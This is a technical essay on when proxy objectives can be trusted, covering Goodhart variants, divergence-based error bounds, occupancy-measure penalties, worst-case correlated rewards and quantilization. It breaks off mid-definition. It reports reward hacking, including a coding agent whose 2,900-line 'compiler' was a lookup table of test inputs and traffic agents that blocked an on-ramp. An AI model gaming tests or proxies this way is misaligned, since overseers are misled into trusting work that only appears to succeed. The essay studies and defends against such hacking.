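# The region in which a proxy objective can be trusted

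## What it means for a proxy to be valid only in a region

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the thing they want. Schools raise test scores because they cannot measure understanding directly. Companies that train language models raise the output of a learned scoring function because nobody can write down what makes an answer good. Such proxies usually track the real aim over some range of behaviour and stop tracking it outside that range. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have tried to define the limits of this range formally. They use different names for it, but the shared idea is a region of validity, which is a set of outcomes, ways of behaving, or levels of optimization within which a stated guarantee links the proxy to the true objective.

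### A school and a test suite

Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics. Their understanding is the *true objective*, the function that measures how good an outcome really is, and nobody can observe it directly. The score on a standard test is the *proxy*. The *proxy error* is the proxy score minus the true value, so it is positive when the proxy overrates an outcome. If a pupil scores 80 with an understanding that deserves 60, the proxy error is 20. The subtraction makes sense only if both quantities share a scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) states this condition explicitly, and in much of real life it is already a strong assumption.

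A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that says which action to take in each situation. In the school example, it is how a teacher spends each lesson. The *base distribution* is the distribution of behaviour on which people assume the proxy is accurate on average. For the school, this is ordinary teaching from years when nobody's job depended on the results. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly selection favours high proxy scores. A school applies a little when it replaces its worst textbook, and a lot when it drills past papers all spring and keeps weak pupils at home on test day. The evidence that the test tracks understanding came from schools that neither drilled like this nor kept weak pupils at home.

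The same parts appear in machine learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the usual sources of proxies: human annotations, labels from other AI systems, and programs that check an answer. A proxy learned from such judgements is called a *reward model*. The checking programs are a clearer illustration because we can count the proxy error.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents (language models that write, run and revise software) on 30 programming jobs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent saw a written specification and a suite of visible tests, but not a second suite of hidden tests. For a database, the visible tests exercise each query feature alone, and the hidden tests combine features in a single query, which the specification already requires the database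 to support. The visible pass rate is the proxy, the hidden pass rate stands in for the true objective, and the difference between them is the proxy error.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points on jobs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on jobs over 25,000 lines. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs. Size explains only about a fifth of the variance, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that a program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may simply contain honest mistakes. The agent's intent hardly matters to the validity of the proxy, because either way passing the visible tests is good evidence of a correct program on a small job and much weaker evidence on a large one.

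### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing examination performance in 1997 (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*). Neither remark covers how the collapse happens or how much pressure it takes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of collapse.

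*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus random error. Picking the highest score then means picking partly for value and partly for luck, so the winner's true value tends to be lower than its score. If value and error both follow normal distributions centred on zero with equal spread, a candidate who scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and one who scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. The shortfall is unavoidable, but the candidate with the higher score is still the better choice, however high the scores go.

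*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection drives the world into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, someone fits too simple a model, such as a low-degree polynomial, to data in which the higher-order terms are small, and selection then moves towards regions where those terms matter. In the second, the relationship itself changes. For example, a wind gauge reads correctly up to its design tolerance and too low beyond it. In their formula for this second case, the true value is the proxy plus one constant when the proxy is at most a threshold *a*, and the proxy plus a different constant when it is above *a*.

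*Causal* Goodhart arises when acting on the proxy breaks the link that made it informative. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with their own aims, as in the possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

A boundary separates a region where the proxy works from one where it does not, and extremal failure is the variant that fits this description. Regressional error is present everywhere and, with noise like that described above, never gives a reason to stop optimizing. Causal failure depends on how a score was produced. If a teacher changes a mark from 60 to 70, the new score is well inside the usual range but worthless. Adversarial failure may have a boundary, but the adversary can move it once it is known. A boundary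 drawn to prevent extremal failure therefore does not prevent the other three.

The boundary of the region is also hard to detect from inside. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization, and that stronger optimization can then enter a very different domain with little or no warning.

### A thousand plans

In an artificial example, an agent chooses among 1,000 plans, each equally likely under the base distribution. The plans are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, and the plan of rank *i* has a score of *i*/10, so scores run from 0.1 to 100. The proxy is exact for 999 of the plans but overrates the top-ranked one by 500.

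The average proxy score is 50.05. The average proxy error is 500/1,000, or 0.5, so the average true value is 49.55. The proxy would look good to anyone who checked it on plans from the base distribution, because a random sample of 100 plans has a 90% chance of containing no error, and the correlation between proxy and true value across all 1,000 plans is 0.87. But the plan with the highest score is truly worth 100 − 500 = −400, while the plan just below it is worth exactly its score of 99.9.

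*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, where a base policy is a base distribution for behaviour that unfolds over time. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones. The proxy is average speed, and the true objective is to minimize total commute time. The two agree well among ordinary drivers. The optimized cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp, so that traffic on the main road flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still, and the commute-time cost rose about 25-fold. The thousand-plan proxy also meets both parts of the definition, since −400 is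 far below 49.55.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

The most direct way to draw the boundary is around a set of outcomes. Suppose the proxy is within *c* of the true value for every outcome in the set. If an optimizer is confined to the set, then however strong it is, the outcome with the best proxy score is worth at most 2*c* less than the best outcome there, because the proxy can overrate the outcome it ranks first by at most *c* and underrate the best outcome by at most *c*. In the thousand-plan example, the set is every plan but the top one, and *c* = 0. Drawing this boundary requires knowing which plan to leave out. Extending the set to all outcomes seldom works, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

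A second kind of boundary encloses policies that behave sufficiently like the base distribution. It can guard against a bad plan that nobody has identified, as long as the plan is rare under the base distribution and the new policy does not make it common. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a policy that must resemble human driving cannot do so often either. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) relies on the same intuition about language models, that outputs that are unlikely under the starting model are more likely to exploit the proxy.

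The third kind of boundary is a level of optimization pressure, which may be set by the number of candidates a selector compares or by the fraction of top-scoring actions from which a quantilizer picks at random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point past which more pressure lowers the true reward the "hacking threshold", and proves that, for the selection methods it covers, true reward changes direction at most once as pressure rises. This is the easiest boundary for an engineer to use, because the engineer can simply reduce the pressure. But it is specific to one method, proxy and base distribution, so the same setting may be harmless for one proxy and ruinous for another.

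### Measuring distance from the base distribution

The basic quantity for measuring how close a policy stays to the base distribution is the *density ratio*, which is how many times likelier an action is under the policy than under the base distribution. It is *w*(*x*) = π(*x*)/*p*(*x*), where π(*x*) is the action's probability under the policy and *p*(*x*) is its probability under the base distribution. If the top plan has a base probability of 1/1,000, an agent that always takes it has a density ratio of 1,000 on that plan and zero on the rest.

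Two summaries of the ratio recur throughout the subject. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy:

KL(π‖*p*) = Σ π(*x*) log *w*(*x*).

The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared density ratio under the base distribution, minus one:

χ²(π‖*p*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *w*(*x*)² − 1.

KL and chi-squared divergence are both zero when the policy equals the base distribution. They can disagree about which of two policies is closer to it when one policy makes a rare action common. Suppose the first policy for the thousand plans draws evenly from the higher-scoring half. Its KL is 0.69, its chi-squared is 1 and its average true value is 74.05. The second takes the top plan 10% of the time and otherwise draws evenly from the remaining 999, for an average true value of 5. Its KL is 0.37, which makes it closer to the base distribution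 by that measure, but its chi-squared is 9.8, about ten times the first policy's. Chi-squared gives more weight to large probability ratios than KL does, and here the large ratio is on the top plan, the one that lowers the average true value.

KL and chi-squared measure how far a policy departs from the base distribution, not whether the departure is good or bad. Always choosing plan 1,000 and always choosing plan 999 are equally far from the base distribution (KL 6.91, chi-squared 999), but plan 1,000 is worth −400 and plan 999 is worth 99.9. Wahi gives a case in which the nearer policy is worse. There are three outcomes, and the proxy is wrong about only one of them. The policy at a KL of 0.013 has an average proxy error of 0.4 because it moves towards that outcome, while the policy at a KL of 0.28 moves away from it and has an average error of 0.15. Limiting the distance therefore limits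 how badly a policy can do only when combined with some assumption about the proxy's errors.

When behaviour unfolds over time, comparing actions one situation at a time can mislead. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated insulin controller: a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy in each situation can end with typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the long-run distribution of states and actions that it visits, with later steps discounted by a factor γ below 1:

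μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{*s*ₜ = *s* and *a*ₜ = *a*} ].

The term in braces is 1 when the policy is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*. The average reward under this distribution equals the policy's normalized discounted return, so density ratios and divergences apply to whole courses of behaviour just as they do to single choices.

The optimizer that is easiest to analyse is *best-of-n*: draw *n* samples from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its distance from the base distribution hardly depends on what the samples are. Replace each sample by its percentile *u* in the proxy ranking. Under the base distribution *u* is uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest of *n* draws has density *n·u*ⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore also the density ratio. The average logarithm of that ratio is log *n* + (*n* − 1)·E[log *u*], and E[log *u*] for the winning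 draw is −1/*n*. Hence

KL(best-of-*n*‖*p*) ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For years people wrote this with an equals sign. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large *n* becomes, while the formula grows for ever. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound under weaker assumptions, identified a case in which equality holds (infinitely many outputs, each with its own score, and a continuous, strictly increasing distribution of scores) and derived the matching chi-squared bound, (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). For the thousand plans this gives:

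| Samples *n* | KL at most | Chi-squared at most | Chance of taking the top plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.26 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 63% |

When *n* exceeds roughly 2,700, the KL formula gives a value above 6.91, the maximum possible for any policy over 1,000 equally likely plans, so the formula is uninformative beyond that point.

### What a guarantee has to specify

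A guarantee that a proxy is valid in a region has to name the region, give a bound that holds inside it, and state the assumption about the error from which the bound follows. "The test is valid for normal use" is therefore not a guarantee. The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues has all three parts. The region is the set of policies that visit only state-action pairs the base policy also visits. The assumption is that proxy and true reward have a known positive correlation under the base policy. The bound is a lower bound on the change in true reward relative to the base policy, which rises with the proxy gain and falls as the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures grows. This lower bound may well be negative, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that the policy improves true reward.

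A lower bound on true value, relative to what the base policy would have achieved, is closer to what a user of the proxy wants to know than the more obvious bound on proxy error, but it is harder to get. Wahi notes that a proxy that overrates every option by the same constant can have an arbitrarily large error and still rank them all correctly. A proxy with a small average error can also lead to a poor choice if the options differ in true value by even less.

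The assumption matters most. A correlation in reference data does not establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point in general form and calls for validation under the selection pressure that the proxy will actually guide. Data from the base distribution can reveal very little about how the proxy performs under that pressure. In the earlier example, if the proxy overrated the top plan by 50,000 instead of 500, the average error under the base distribution would rise from 0.5 to 50, but a sample of 100 plans would still have a 90% chance of showing no error.

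## Bounding the error when behaviour shifts away from the base distribution

A proxy that is accurate on average over the base distribution may be much less accurate under a policy that behaves differently. A few inequalities bound its error under the new policy. Each combines a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base distribution with some fact about the proxy's errors on that distribution. The bounds differ greatly in how much error they allow.

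### When the error has a limit everywhere

The strongest assumption is that the proxy error *e*(*x*) never exceeds some constant *c* in size, whatever the outcome *x*. As the first section showed, a perfect optimizer of such a proxy loses at most 2*c*. The post *Bounding Goodhart’s Law* splits this loss into three parts. Write V(π) for a policy's average true value and S(π) for its average proxy score. Let π\* be the truly best policy and π̂ the policy that scores highest on the proxy. Then

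V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − S(π\*)] + [S(π\*) − S(π̂)] + [S(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest proxy score. The first bracket is how far the best policy's true value exceeds its proxy score, and the last is how far the chosen policy's proxy score exceeds its true value. In the thousand-plan example, the three brackets are 0, −0.1 and 500, which add up to the loss of 499.9. Errors on outcomes that neither policy produces do not add to the loss, so the post recommends a proxy that errs on the low side where information is lacking.

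The same identity holds with any other policy in place of π\*. The base policy is a convenient choice because people can check the proxy on what the base policy does, but they usually don't know what the best policy would do. A guarantee relative to the best policy also requires the base distribution to give reasonable probability to the best outcomes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) measures this property, known as coverage, by the chi-squared divergence between a reward-seeking policy and the starting model.

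In a comment on the post, Abram Demski called an error limit that holds everywhere very unrealistic in many cases, because a few outcomes probably have enormous errors, such as those in which an agent completely fools the measuring device. He suggested instead assuming that the average error is low under some distribution, for example the distribution of plans that people might think up.

### Reweighting the base distribution

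To get from an average under the base distribution *p* to an average under a new policy π, multiply and divide by *p*(*x*):

E_π[*e*] = Σ π(*x*) *e*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *w*(*x*) *e*(*x*) = E_p[*w*·*e*],

where *w*(*x*) is the density ratio. Statisticians call this step a change of measure. It works only if *p*(*x*) is positive wherever π(*x*) is. If the ratio never exceeds *W*, it follows at once that

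E_π[*e*] ≤ *W* · E_p[|*e*|].

The inequality uses the absolute error because overratings and underratings can cancel in a plain average. Suppose a proxy overrates half of all outcomes by 10 and underrates the other half by 10. Its average error is zero, but a policy that picks only overrated outcomes has a density ratio of 2 and an average error of 10. The average absolute error is 10, so the inequality limits the policy's average error to 2 × 10 = 20. Counting underratings as zero lowers the average to 5 and the limit to 10, which is the policy's actual average error.

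In the thousand-plan example, a policy that draws evenly from the top 10% of plans by proxy score makes each of those 100 plans ten times as likely as before, so *W* = 10. The average error under the base distribution is 0.5, so the bound is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The actual average error is also 5, because one of the 100 plans has an error of 500 and the rest have none. The bound is exact here because the only plan with any error has the maximum density ratio. If that plan had ranked 500th, the new policy would never have chosen it and the actual error would have been 0, but the bound would still have been 5.

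The policy is worth 95.05 − 5 = 90.05 on average, compared with 49.55 for the base distribution. Among policies that keep the ratio below *W*, the one that draws from the top 1/*W* of the base distribution has the highest average proxy score. The quantilizers in the next section are based on this result.

### Bounds from chi-squared and KL divergence

A single action with a huge ratio can make *W* useless even if the policy otherwise resembles the base distribution. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared ratio instead of taking its maximum. Let *ē* be the average error under the base distribution and σₑ its standard deviation there. Since the quantity *w* − 1 averages to zero under *p*, subtracting *ē* from the error changes nothing:

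E_π[*e*] − *ē* = Σ *p*(*x*) (*w*(*x*) − 1) (*e*(*x*) − *ē*).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products by the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of *w* − 1 is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and that of *e* − *ē* is the standard deviation, so

E_π[*e*] − *ē* ≤ σₑ · √χ²(π‖*p*).

For the policy that draws from the top 10% of plans, the chi-squared divergence is 0.1 × 10² − 1 = 9. One plan in a thousand is off by 500, so the error has a standard deviation of about 15.8, and the average error can rise by at most √9 × 15.8, or about 47. The actual rise is 4.5, about a tenth of the bound. But a policy that takes the top plan 9.6% of the time and otherwise draws evenly from the rest has the same divergence and reaches the bound. Its average error is 47.9 and its average true value is about 7. Anyone who knows only that the divergence is 9 has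 to allow for the second policy.

The chi-squared bound is tighter under heavy selection. Best-of-*n* can make an outcome at most *n* times as likely, so for *n* = 1,000 the density-ratio bound on the average error is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. The chi-squared divergence is at most 499, which limits the average error to about 354, compared with an actual average error of 316.

The KL bound needs a stronger assumption. For a positive number λ, define a distribution *p*_λ that is proportional to *p*(*x*)·exp(λ*e*(*x*)) and so favours overrated outcomes. No KL divergence is negative. Writing out KL(π‖*p*_λ) ≥ 0 and rearranging gives

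E_π[*e*] ≤ (1/λ) · (KL(π‖*p*) + log E_p[exp(λ*e*)]).

This holds for every λ > 0, and the λ that minimises the right-hand side gives the best bound. The last term is an exponential moment of the error, and it must be finite for some λ. If very large errors are too common for that, as with the heavy-tailed errors discussed in a later section, a small KL divergence does not limit the average error. If all errors lie in an interval of width *M*, the moment is always finite, and the inequality leads to the simpler form that Wahi uses, in which the average error changes by at most *M*·√(KL/2).

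The top-10% policy has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.30, from the base distribution. With the best λ, the bound on average error at this divergence is 216, and a policy with the same divergence reaches it by taking the top plan 43% of the time. The simpler form of the bound allows the average error to change by 536, although no plan has an error above 500.

| Distance measure | Value for the top 10% | Fact used about the base errors | Average error at most |
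|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | Average size, 0.5 | 5 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | Mean, and standard deviation of 15.8 | 47.9 |
| KL divergence | 2.30 | Whole distribution of errors | 216 |
| KL divergence | 2.30 | Mean, and range of 500 | 537 |

Developers of language models usually penalize KL divergence in training, but it gives the weakest guarantee here because it increases only slightly when a rare action becomes common. Raising a plan's probability from 0.1% to 43% makes it 430 times as likely, but that ratio enters KL only through its logarithm, which is about 6.

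### The domain-adaptation bound

Machine-learning theorists met the same problem in domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from labelled examples in a source domain and then works in a target domain. Ben-David and colleagues published the classical bound in 2010. As *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) states it, a classifier *h* from a class H has error rates that satisfy

target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + *d* + λ_H.

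The probability that two classifiers in H disagree can differ between the source and target domains. Here *d* is the largest such difference over all pairs in H. The constant λ_H is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier with the lowest combined error. In the target domain, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most *d* higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

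Estimating *d* requires no true labels, only unlabelled samples from both domains, although *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* warns that the search over all pairs can be hard in practice. The term λ_H depends on target labels, so the source data alone can't determine it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David and colleagues as saying that if λ_H is large, no classifier does well in both domains, so there is no hope of finding a good target classifier by training on the source alone.

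For a proxy under optimization, the bound has two weaknesses. The first is that it adds the distance to the source error instead of multiplying them, so the distance term stays just as large when the source error falls to zero. Ben-David and colleagues have a companion bound that uses total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For the top 10% of plans, this distance is 0.9, and the companion bound allows an error rate above 100%. The density ratio correctly limits the rate to 10 × 0.1% = 1%. The second weakness is that an error rate measures how often mistakes occur, not how large they are, so it is 1% whether the bad plan is worth −400 or −40,000.

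### Correlated proxies

All these inequalities bound the proxy error, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues bound the true improvement by applying Cauchy–Schwarz to a different quantity. They rescale the proxy and the true reward to get *z*_S and *z*_V, which each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy is *r-correlated* if *z*_S·*z*_V has average *r* > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

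The definition allows the proxy to be very wrong on rare states. It also applies to learned proxies. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base distribution is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. For the thousand plans, this fraction is 0.24, so the correlation must be at least 0.76, and the actual value is 0.87.

Now consider *z*_S − *r*·*z*_V, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the base policy it has mean 0 and variance 1 − *r*². By the same argument as before, its average under a new policy is at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²). Rearranging gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

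(V(π) − V(*p*))/σ_V ≥ (1/*r*) · [ (S(π) − S(*p*))/σ_S − √((1 − *r*²)·χ²) ],

where σ_V and σ_S are the standard deviations of true reward and proxy under the base policy, and χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. The factor 1/*r* seems to favour weak proxies, but it does not. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the right-hand side can never exceed (1 − √(1 − *r*²))/*r* times √χ². At a chi-squared divergence of 9, that allows a guaranteed gain of at most 0.15 standard deviations if *r* = 0.1, and of 1.88 if *r* = 0.9.

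For the top 10% of plans, the proxy gain is 45 points, or 1.56 standard deviations, and the penalty is 1.47. The bound guarantees a true improvement of 3.2 points, while the actual improvement is 40.5. Drawing from the top 30% instead raises the guarantee to 17 points. The top 10% happens to be the best fraction to draw from under this proxy, so someone who maximizes the bound will select less strongly than they should. Finding that out requires knowing where the error is.

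Sometimes the bound guarantees no improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct two environments. In one, some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the lower bound is never above zero. In the other, maximizing the bound leads to a policy that is optimal for the true reward. Whether the bound is useful therefore depends on the environment, not on the correlation alone. Staying with the base policy is always a safe default, since it makes the bound zero.

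### Penalizing where a policy goes instead of what it does

In ordinary language-model training, the model gets a prompt, writes one response and receives one reward, so the distribution of actions alone determines the outcome. This is no longer true when a task takes many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no penalty on the divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement, whichever standard divergence it uses and however it scales that divergence.

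In a numerical version of their counterexample, an agent nearly always starts in a good state, from which it can slip into a bad one and stay there. The base policy slips with probability 1% per step, and a new policy with probability 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy spends half its discounted time in the good state and the new policy only a third, although the KL divergence between their actions in that state is just 0.004. The proxy gives the bad state a higher reward than the good one, but it agrees with the true reward on two other states, which keeps the overall correlation positive. As the discount factor approaches 1 and the slips become correspondingly rarer, the action divergence shrinks towards zero, but the share of discounted time each policy spends in each state hardly changes.

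Occupancy measures reflect the shift directly, but they have no simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, which they use to compute the penalty. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

They tested it on four realistic tasks, including the traffic simulator from the first section. In a pandemic simulator, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political damage that some decisions cause. In glucose regulation, the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In the language task, the proxy is a reward model built on a network of 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five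 runs, with the best penalty strength for each method; higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
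| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

In every task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without a penalty led to a much lower true reward than the base policy's. In glucose regulation, the action penalty did not help at all, whereas the occupancy penalty achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the gain was small even though a large one was possible. A KL penalty on the states visited scored −10.24 there, better than chi-squared, so the results favour chi-squared over KL less consistently than they favour occupancy penalties over action penalties.

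For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so only the choice of divergence, KL or chi-squared, differs. Median reward differs only slightly between the two, but one of the five KL runs collapsed. When another model compared the runs' answers with the base policy's, the KL runs won between 12% and 54% of comparisons, and the chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54%.

These results use the best penalty strength, and finding it required the true reward. Someone who has only a proxy cannot tune the method this way.

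### The worst case over all correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the correlation assumption and ask what the least favourable true reward would be. Any reward with correlation *r* to the proxy has the form

*z*_V = *r*·*z*_S + √(1 − *r*²)·*u*,

where *u* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. Nothing else restricts *u*, so an imagined adversary may choose it to hurt a given policy as much as possible. Let *A* be the policy's average *z*_S. Cauchy–Schwarz, restricted to functions uncorrelated with the proxy, puts the worst-case average of *z*_V at

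*r*·*A* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − *A*²).

Unlike the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, this one subtracts *A*² inside the root, because the adversary cannot exploit the part of the policy's shift from the base distribution that comes from pursuing the proxy. The guaranteed improvement rises from 17 to 19 points for the top 30% of the thousand plans, but hardly changes for the top 10%.

Liu and colleagues train policies to maximize this worst case and compare them with ORPO. On a scale where the base policy scores zero, the worst-case score rose from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic, from about −5.3 million to −63 in the pandemic simulator, from −27.5 to −1.7 in glucose regulation, and from −1.84 to −0.10 in the language task. Every score is still negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the base policy under every reward that fits the assumption.

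The extra caution had mixed effects on the true reward. The worst-case policy scored higher than ORPO in the pandemic simulator (−11.0 against −12.8) and slightly higher in glucose regulation, but lower in traffic (−750 against −666, with the base policy at −1,004) and slightly lower in the language task.

Knowing more about the true reward makes the worst case less severe. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars. Against the worst reward of that form, these policies scored above the base policy, by 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When the worst-case reward could also include features of the true reward that the training had left out, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. So the guarantee of a positive score holds only if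 the list of features is complete.

The correlation *r* is itself an assumption, and a wrong value can make the result much worse. In traffic, worst-case training with *r* = 0.3 produced a true reward of −750. With *r* = 0.1 the reward was −1,428 and with *r* = 0.9 it was −1,337, both worse than doing nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating *r* from a sample with true labels, but a sample can miss rare errors. In the example of the thousand plans, a sample of 100 contains no error nine times out of ten, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the penalty disappears.

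### Low training error and high regret

Developers usually report a reward model's error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) relates this error to *regret*, the true value lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward instead of the truly optimal one. The paper proves that if the data distribution gives positive probability to every state and action, a sufficiently small average error guarantees small regret. But it also proves that for any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions under which a reward model can have that error while its optimal policy has high regret. This can happen when some bad policy keeps to states and actions that are rare in the data, because the reward model can overrate all of them while barely raising its average error. Penalties that keep the policy near a reference policy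 do not, in general, remove the problem.

To rule out disaster, the average error must be smaller the less probable the rarest plan is. Suppose again that there are 1,000 equally likely plans, this time with true values from 0.1 to 100 and no flaw built in. A learned proxy that overrates the worst plan by 100 and is right about the rest will rank the worst plan first, though its average error is only 0.1. With a million equally likely plans on the same scale, an average error of 0.0001 would permit the same mistake. A language model has astronomically many possible responses, so no realistic test set comes close to establishing the accuracy needed.

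Training on an accurate reward model can also make almost no progress. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy step by step towards outputs that earn more reward. It proves that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still improve the true reward arbitrarily slowly, because it gives the policy's typical outputs nearly equal rewards, which provide only a weak training signal. A much less accurate model with better separated rewards can improve the true reward faster, at least for a while. Slow progress is much less harmful than hacking, but ranking accuracy on the base distribution detects neither.

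### Equal distances and unequal danger

The inequalities limit the possible damage at a given distance from the base distribution, but they do not rank policies by danger. Of the two policies above with a chi-squared divergence of 9, one is worth 90.05 and the other about 7.

Staying close to the base distribution also gives little protection when the proxy is wrong about common behaviour. Wahi works through a case with five possible outputs. The most common has a base probability of one half, and the proxy scores it at 0.9 although it is worth nothing. Shifting the distribution towards that output raises the average proxy score to 0.87 and lowers the average true value from 0.31 to 0.04, though no output becomes twice as likely as before. The inequalities still hold, but they are useful only if the proxy's error under the base distribution is small, and here it is not.

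If one set of policies contains another, the largest proxy error in the bigger set is at least as large as in the smaller one. Relaxing a limit on any distance measure therefore never lowers the worst-case error. However, Wahi notes that an optimizer with more freedom may never find the worst policy.

Base data cannot bound the error where the base distribution has zero probability. The density ratio is infinite there, and so are both divergences. In the worst-case analysis of Liu and colleagues, the correlation constraint does not restrict the reward in such states, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. Policies can reach such states in practice. In the traffic task, the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time on states and actions that the discriminator marked as unseen under the base policy. Liu and colleagues halved that share by training ORPO's discriminator more thoroughly,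 and their own method reduced it to zero. The discriminator found no such states in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they caution that it may only have failed to recognize them.

Even rare visits to states the base policy never reaches can determine a policy's worst-case score. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, Liu and colleagues give the worst-case score of the ORPO policy as −1.51 + 0.00025·R_min, where R_min is the lowest possible reward for any state and action. If R_min is −100, the unseen states hardly affect the score. If it is −1,000,000, the score is about −250, and no amount of data from the base policy would show which case holds.

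## Quantilization: limiting how far selection can go

A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. Jessica Taylor developed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, as an alternative to maximizers, which always take the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent whose job is to cure cancer. A maximizer might reduce cancer rates by spreading some other fatal illness. If the base distribution consists of actions people would take, that plan is extremely rare in it, and a quantilizer can make it at most 1/*q* times as likely.

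### The definition and the cost bound

Let S(*x*) be the proxy score of action *x*, and let *t* be the score at which the top fraction *q* of the base distribution ends. The quantilizer's policy is

π_q(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q* if S(*x*) > *t*,
π_q(*x*) = *r*·*p*(*x*)/*q* if S(*x*) = *t*,
π_q(*x*) = 0 if S(*x*) < *t*,

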